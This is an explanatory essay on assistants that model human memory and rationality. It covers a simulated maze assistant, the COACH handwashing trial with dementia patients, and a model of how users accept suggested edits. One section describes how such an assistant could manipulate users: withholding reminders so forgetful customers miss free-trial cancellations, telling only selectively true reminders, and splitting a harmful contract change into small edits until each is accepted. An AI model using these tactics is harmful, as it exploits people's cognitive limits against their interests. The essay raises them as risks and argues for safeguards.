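Assistants built on language models may rely on whatever assumptions about human behaviour those models have learned. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of choices people made between gambles. The predicted choices were closer than the real ones to always picking the gamble with the higher average payout.

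The models did better at matching how people interpret each other. The preferences they inferred from a person's choice agreed closely with those inferred by human judges, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An assistant that makes the same assumption could seem perceptive to everyone and still mistake a person's lapses for preferences.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but nobody appears to have published the same comparison for models released in 2026. In the nearest recent evidence, from Horter and colleagues, the stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, picked out the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on a set of 205 questions. It can therefore recognize typical human errors when asked to find them, but a model that does this very well could still underestimate how often the person it is talking to makes them.

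## Help fitted to what a person remembers and can check

An assistant that has estimated how fast someone forgets still has to decide when to speak and what to say. Zhu and colleagues built one that makes this decision in the T-maze. The assistant has its own POMDP, whose state includes the maze, the person's memory record and their rate of forgetting $\theta$. It can see the maze, and it estimates the memory record and $\theta$ with the nested particle filter.

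At each step, the assistant chooses one of three actions:

- It does nothing, at no cost.
- It gives a memory hint, which reminds the person of something they saw earlier, at a small cost.
- It gives an action hint, which tells the person the best next move, at a higher cost.

Its reward is the person's reward minus penalties for its hints. The penalties represent the effort a hint takes the person to deal with and the computation needed to produce it, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the values they used.

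They also had to assume how people react. In their simulation, a person always believes a memory hint, and the lost sight returns to their record, where it can fade again. An action hint leaves the record unchanged, and the person follows it only when unsure what to do. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the person's choice:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\,\ln P(a)$$

Someone equally likely to go left or right has an entropy of 0.69, while someone 95% likely to go left has an entropy of 0.20. If the threshold for taking advice were 0.5, only the first person would listen. The assistant can therefore correct a confident mistake only with a memory hint. But a woman who clearly remembers leaving her phone in the study may not believe a program that tells her she left it in the bedroom. Zhu and colleagues base both assumptions on intuitions about how people treat advice and give no data.

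### What the assistant learned to do

The assistant learned its policy by trial and error on simulated people. It rarely helped those with $\theta$ of 0.3 or below. It gave noticeably more memory hints and action hints from 0.4 to 0.8, and relied more on action hints at 0.9 and above. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues show, people with $\theta$ of 0.4 or 0.6 occasionally got a memory hint just before the turn. A person with $\theta = 1$ got only an action hint, on the last step.

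The system learned only which kind of hint to give. Fixed rules supplied the content, either the best move given the true state of the maze or a sight from a list that the researchers' criterion had marked as important. Choosing the content is easy when there is one object to remember, but an ordinary morning at home contains hundreds of sights, and finding the one worth mentioning may be the hardest part of helping.

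How forgetful a person must be before a reminder is worthwhile depends on the penalty for giving one. Suppose the right end is worth 0.82, as in the earlier example with one look and a limit of 30 steps. If the person has forgotten the object with probability $q$, a reminder just before the turn raises their chance of turning correctly by $q/2$, which is worth $0.41q$. After one look and three steps of decay, $q$ is 0.27 at $\theta = 0.1$, 0.66 at 0.3 and 0.78 at 0.4. A reminder with a penalty of 0.1 would be worthwhile from $\theta = 0.1$ upwards, and one with a penalty of 0.3 only from 0.4 upwards. The boundary that Zhu and colleagues found therefore reflects the penalty they set for a reminder as well as people's memories.

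They explain the direct advice at high $\theta$ by saying these people would forget a reminder immediately. But in their equations, the reminder takes effect after that step's forgetting, so even someone with $\theta = 1$ would hold the right belief for one move, which should be enough on the last step. Another possible reason is that the simulated person with $\theta = 1$ never remembered the object during training, and so never learned to act on that knowledge. A real person told where to go would not have this problem.

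Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with an assistant that treats everyone alike or with no help, and they do not say how often people reached the right end. Their results show that the help varied sensibly with $\theta$, but not that anyone benefited from the variation. In the example above, reminding everyone before the turn would do almost as well as adapting to $\theta$. Across the 11 values of $\theta$, adapting would add an average of 0.01 to the reward if the penalty for a reminder were 0.1, and 0.06 if it were 0.3. An assistant that could also tell whether the person had forgotten on this particular trip should do better.

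### Handwashing prompts in a care home

COACH, which researchers have tried with people, guides people with dementia through washing their hands. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues planned the prompts of an earlier version with a model that had no hidden variables. In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested a version that uses a POMDP.

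A camera follows the person's hands and the towel, and the system uses this to estimate which stage of washing they have reached, how aware they are, how well they respond to prompts and how severe their dementia is. It assumes that responsiveness changes from day to day and that severity changes more slowly. It can wait, give a spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video, or call a caregiver. The first prompt for the tap is "you're washing your hands. Can you turn the water on?", which combines a memory hint with an action hint.

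Six residents of a care home in Toronto took part. Each had 40 sessions, one per weekday, in alternating blocks of ten without COACH and ten with it. Washing had five essential steps.

| Participant | Steps done without the caregiver's help, COACH off | COACH on | Caregiver interactions per session, COACH off | COACH on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
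| Woman, 89 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |

With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps independently and interacted with the caregiver about 60% less. The first two people in the table account for 93% of the drop in interactions. Both did worse when the researchers switched COACH off and better when it was back on, so practice alone does not explain their improvement.

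The prompts may not explain all of the improvement. If everyone had 20 sessions with COACH, the scores imply that people completed about 65 more steps independently in total than without it, but only 30 steps directly followed a correct prompt. Without COACH, the caregiver stayed with the person and helped as usual, while with COACH she watched from the hallway and came in only if the system called her or she was worried. Mihailidis and colleagues say that COACH probably waited longer than most caregivers would, and that people sometimes carried on correctly after a pause. Sessions in which the caregiver waited outside and nothing prompted the person would have shown how much of the improvement came from the prompts and how much from being left to try.

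#### Ignored prompts and false alarms

COACH gave 299 prompts, of which 152 were wrong. People ignored 253 of the 299, including 117 of the 147 correct ones, and one woman told the system to "shut up". The most common wrong prompt was to use the soap, often after people had finished washing. The designers had made the system's confidence that washing was complete fall over time so that it could recover from a mistake. As a result, it might tell anyone who dried their hands slowly to start again.

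The 81-year-old man followed prompts more readily than anyone else, whether the prompts were right or wrong. False alarms often confused him and sent him back to an earlier step, and the caregiver then had to resolve the confusion. His case is a reason to be cautious about the maze's assumption that people always believe a reminder, because wrong reminders do the most harm to people who trust them.

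The 89-year-old woman usually skipped the soap. When COACH told her to use it, she would often answer "No thank you, I don't want to", though she would use it when the caregiver asked. (According to the reported scores, she completed all five steps without human help, which is hard to reconcile with this account.) She may have disliked soap, or disliked taking orders from a machine. COACH has a fixed goal, so its user model cannot represent either preference and can treat her refusal only as poor awareness or responsiveness.

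### Other prompting systems

A memory hint may not help someone who remembers what to do but doesn't recognize the cup. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2012) therefore models such abilities separately. To open a box of tea bags, for example, a person has to recall what is in it and see that a closed box can be opened. The system has a different prompt for each missing ability, such as shining a light on a cup that the person fails to recognize. It penalizes every prompt because the researchers value the person's independence. They tested the method in simulations and with an actor.

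COACH's recorded prompts also have the same emotional tone every time. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) proposes fitting the tone to the individual, but the evidence again comes from simulations. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025), a robot chooses among silence, encouragement, a cue and an instruction. The people it helps are simulated, and their cognitive and emotional states change at random, with probabilities that depend on the robot's help.

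Most trials with people have been small or have used simpler equipment. The systematic review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* describes two studies of handwashing prompts on a wall-mounted screen. One was the COACH trial, and the other, with eight people, found video more effective than sound alone. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reviews 13 studies of prompting. In five, spoken prompts significantly improved people's ability to do everyday tasks such as making coffee. The equipment was a Walkman and a light beam that the person interrupted by reaching for something, and it did not estimate anyone's memory.

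*Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* cites a review of 30 studies of prompting systems for people with cognitive impairments. It notes that systems that prompt automatically tend to support only one activity. Other systems have the user press a button for the next step, but Mihailidis and colleagues argue that designers cannot reasonably expect this of people with Alzheimer's disease. Their argument is a good reason to detect when someone is stuck, but a weaker reason to estimate that person's abilities. The COACH trial also did not compare adaptive prompts with fixed ones.

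### When a suggestion is hard to check

People who remember everything may still be unable to judge the help they get. A writer may have no time to check a complete rewrite of a long letter, however good it is. In their 2026 work on users who accept or reject suggested changes, Zhu and colleagues start with a version of the Boltzmann formula in which the user has a default answer, the one they would give without much thought. If $q$ is the probability of each answer by default and $U$ is its value, the user's answer $y$ has probability

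$$P(y) \;\propto\; q(y)\,e^{\kappa U(y)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the rationality parameter, written $\beta$ in earlier sections. A user with a $\kappa$ of zero just gives the default answer. Zhu and colleagues assume that the default leans further towards rejection the more the proposal would change, which gives

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,[\,\Delta V-\rho\, g(d)\,]}}$$

$\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for the user than what they have now, and $d$ is how different the two are. The function $g$ converts that distance into how hard the proposal is to check, and $\rho$ is how strongly that difficulty deters this user.

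A rejection is ambiguous because the answer depends only on the difference $\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)$. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the writer turns down the rewritten letter. The rewrite might be worth 3 to her, with a penalty of 4 for checking it. Or it might make the letter worse by 1 and be easy to check. Either way, she accepts it with a probability of about 27%, so offering it again would never show which is true.

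Offering half the rewrite could help show whether she rejected the full version because it was hard to check or because she disliked it. Suppose this halves the change in value and, because $g(d) = d^2$, cuts the penalty to a quarter. She then accepts with probability 62% if checking was the problem and 38% if she disliked the rewrite. An assistant that ignored the difficulty of checking would treat the first rejection as evidence about her taste and might stop offering changes she would have liked.

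The formula doesn't account for the opposite reaction, in which people approve a long change because they can't face checking it. An assistant using the formula would conclude from such an approval that the user valued the change highly or found it easy to check, and might then propose even longer ones. Zhu and colleagues base their assumption on evidence that people prefer to leave things as they are and that complex tasks are harder to evaluate, but neither finding rules out careless approval.

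### The most informative proposals are likely to fail

Zhu and colleagues use an example to show what an assistant can learn from each answer. A proposal at distance $t$ is worth $t$ to the user, the penalty is $0.5t^2$ and $\kappa$ is 1. The log-odds of acceptance are then $t - 0.5t^2$, which is zero at $t = 2$. Beyond that distance, the user is more likely to reject the proposal than accept it.

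To measure how much one answer says about $\rho$, they use Fisher information, which is high when a small change in $\rho$ would noticeably change the pattern of answers. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, it equals

$$I = \kappa^2\, g(t)^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

| Distance $t$ | Value gain | Penalty | Chance of acceptance | Information about $\rho$ | Chance of acceptance if $\rho$ were 0.4 instead of 0.5 |
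|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 | 35% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.7% |

We learn little about $\rho$ from a person's answer to a small edit, since almost anyone could check it, or to a huge one, since almost everyone would reject it. The information peaks at a distance of about 3.03, where the chance of acceptance is 17%. The answer is most uncertain at $t = 2$, but the answer to a slightly larger proposal is more sensitive to $\rho$, and this gain at first outweighs the loss of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always lies where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided the penalty grows without limit and eventually outpaces the value gain.

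That result does not mean an assistant should usually aim for rejection. It measures how informative an answer is about $\rho$ when everything else about the user is fixed. If the assistant is also unsure what the proposal is worth to the user, a rejection at $t = 3$ may only mean that the proposal was worth less than 3. Rejections also use up the user's time and patience. In this model, the assistant loses only a turn when it is rejected, whereas COACH's users became less likely to finish washing when wrong prompts frustrated them.

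### What the simulated users accepted

The first test is shaped like a tree. The user starts at the bottom of a short trunk with four branches and wants to reach the tip of one branch. The assistant doesn't know which one and can make at most five proposals to get the user there.

With $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, jumping straight to the right tip would be worth 9.5 but carry a penalty of 10.8. The user would accept it only 21% of the time. They would accept the first point on the right branch 69% of the time, and the tip from there 96% of the time. Splitting the change into two steps helps a lot, if the assistant can find the right branch.

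Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from the user's first answer. They compared it with several others, over 200 runs each:

| Planner | Runs that reached the right tip |
|---|---|
| Knows everything about the user and looks two proposals ahead | 99.0% |
| Looks two ahead but ignores what the first answer would teach it | 76.5% |
| Looks two ahead and includes what it would learn (their planner) | 51.5% |
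| Looks one ahead | 21.5% |
| Proposes at random | 9.5% |

Looking further ahead clearly helped. But a simpler version of Zhu and colleagues' planner beat the full version by 25 percentage points, a result they report in an appendix but not in their main table. They say that in this task the user's real answers are informative whether or not the assistant plans for them. That could explain why planning to learn didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. When checking was less of a burden ($\rho = 0.18$), the full planner did no better than planners that look only one proposal ahead.

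They designed a second test in which planning to learn should matter. There are two possible goals and only two proposals. Both goals are attractive to every user, with the preferred one worth 5 and the other worth 4, so accepting a goal reveals little about which one the user prefers. Each route has a halfway point, worth 1 on the way to the preferred goal and −3 on the way to the other. At the settings used, a user accepts the right halfway point 62% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that the user prefers that route by about 21, and a rejection divides them by about 2.6.

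Their planner always proposed a halfway point first and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. The version that ignores what it would learn never proposed a halfway point first and reached the preferred goal in 55.5%. The average value to the user was only slightly higher with their planner, 4.73 compared with 4.54, because the wrong goal was nearly as good. When the researchers made the wrong halfway point less unattractive, at −1, the planner stopped testing and lost most of its advantage. Neither experiment shows whether this kind of planning would help if the formula were wrong.

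### Restoring a belief or steering an action

Reminders are preferable mainly because the assistant may be wrong about what the person wants. If it reminds the woman in the kitchen that she took a call in the bedroom, she can ignore it and go on collecting cups, but if it tells her to go to the bedroom and she obeys, it has interrupted her. A reminder lets her combine the missing fact with what she knows and the assistant doesn't. It may also help with her next decision, whereas an instruction gives her no information about where the phone is.

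The assistant in the maze has no such reason, since it already knows the goal and the best move. It gives memory hints because they carry a smaller penalty than action hints, or because a confident person would ignore an instruction. It favors restoring beliefs largely because of a penalty that the designers chose. They could have a good reason for that choice, such as respect for the person's independence, but the assistant could not learn how much that independence is worth by observing what people do in the maze.

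Instructions are better when a reminder isn't enough. The 88-year-old woman with severe dementia sometimes needed physical help, which no fact about the soap could have replaced. An urgent danger, such as a pan on fire, also leaves no time to remember. In the trial, when someone did not respond, COACH usually moved from a spoken prompt to a video and then to the caregiver. This suits a person who hasn't understood, but it put more pressure on the woman who said she didn't want any soap after she had refused. An assistant that assigned some probability to her having a different goal could treat a clear "no" as evidence about what she wants, as the 2026 model partly does.

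Someone also has to decide which goals the system serves. Grześ and colleagues hope that caregivers and relatives will eventually be able to specify prompting systems themselves. That would save experts' time and involve people who know the person well. But a daughter who enters the steps for making tea also decides that her father should be making tea, and the system may then prompt him when he leaves to do something he prefers.

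### Using a person's limits against them

A model of what someone forgets can serve other people's interests as easily as their own. The assistant in the maze maximizes the person's reward minus a penalty for hints. If a shop replaced the person's reward with its own revenue, the same algorithm would learn which hints raise sales and when customers are uncertain enough to follow them. It could also learn to withhold reminders when forgetting raises revenue. Suppose a free trial turns into a paid subscription after 30 days. A customer who forgets it with probability 0.01 a day has a 74% chance of remembering in time to cancel, while one who forgets it with probability 0.1 a day has a 4% chance. A seller who knew these rates could target the trial at the customers most likely to forget it.

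Reminders can mislead even when they are all true. If a woman has had three good meals and three bad ones at a restaurant and has forgotten them all, an assistant that mentions only the good ones leaves her with a biased belief. She would have no way to notice, because the model's guarantee that she believes each reminder doesn't cover the ones left out.

Breaking a change into small steps carries a similar risk. Suppose four edits each make a contract worse for the user by 0.5, with $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. By the acceptance formula, the user would accept all four proposed as one change about once in 900 attempts. They would accept each edit proposed separately 31% of the time, so an assistant that kept asking would need about 13 proposals on average to get all four through. Limiting repeated requests would help, as would showing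 the user the total change since the start instead of only the latest edit.

A better estimate of $\theta$ or $\rho$ makes each of these tactics work better, so accurate inference does not protect people from them. Safeguards have to govern what the assistant maximizes, who can see its estimates and whether it may use them for anything other than helping the person. The examples do not show that companies use such models for these tactics.

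### Agreeing to have one's memory assessed

The participants in the COACH trial had moderate or severe dementia, and Mihailidis and colleagues obtained written consent from the people who made decisions for them. An ethics board approved the study. Medical research has these safeguards, but someone who installs a household assistant may not realize that it estimates their memory.

The estimate could easily become a diagnosis. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that a future COACH might detect changes in a person's dementia by watching everyday tasks over weeks or months. They point out that the system's ratings agreed with a standard test of cognitive impairment. But the system put five people in one category and only the 81-year-old man, who had the highest test score, in another. Picking one of the six at random would have singled him out one time in six.

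Even a fairly accurate detector would worry many people needlessly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have serious memory loss, and the assistant flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 140 people, of whom only 45, or about a third, have the condition. The others may be tired, distracted or looking for something the assistant doesn't know about. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only leads to an unneeded reminder, but it could do a great deal of harm if it reached an employer, an insurer or a licensing office. Agreeing to reminders should therefore not count as agreeing to an assessment, and an assistant could delete its estimate once it had decided whether to speak.

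There is a good argument for asking early. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest introducing COACH at an early stage of dementia, so that it can learn how a person likes to wash before they need much help. At that stage, the person could also consent for themselves and say who should be told if their memory gets worse. They may later forget that they agreed, so the assistant would need to remind them from time to time that it is watching, and would have to stop watching if they object.
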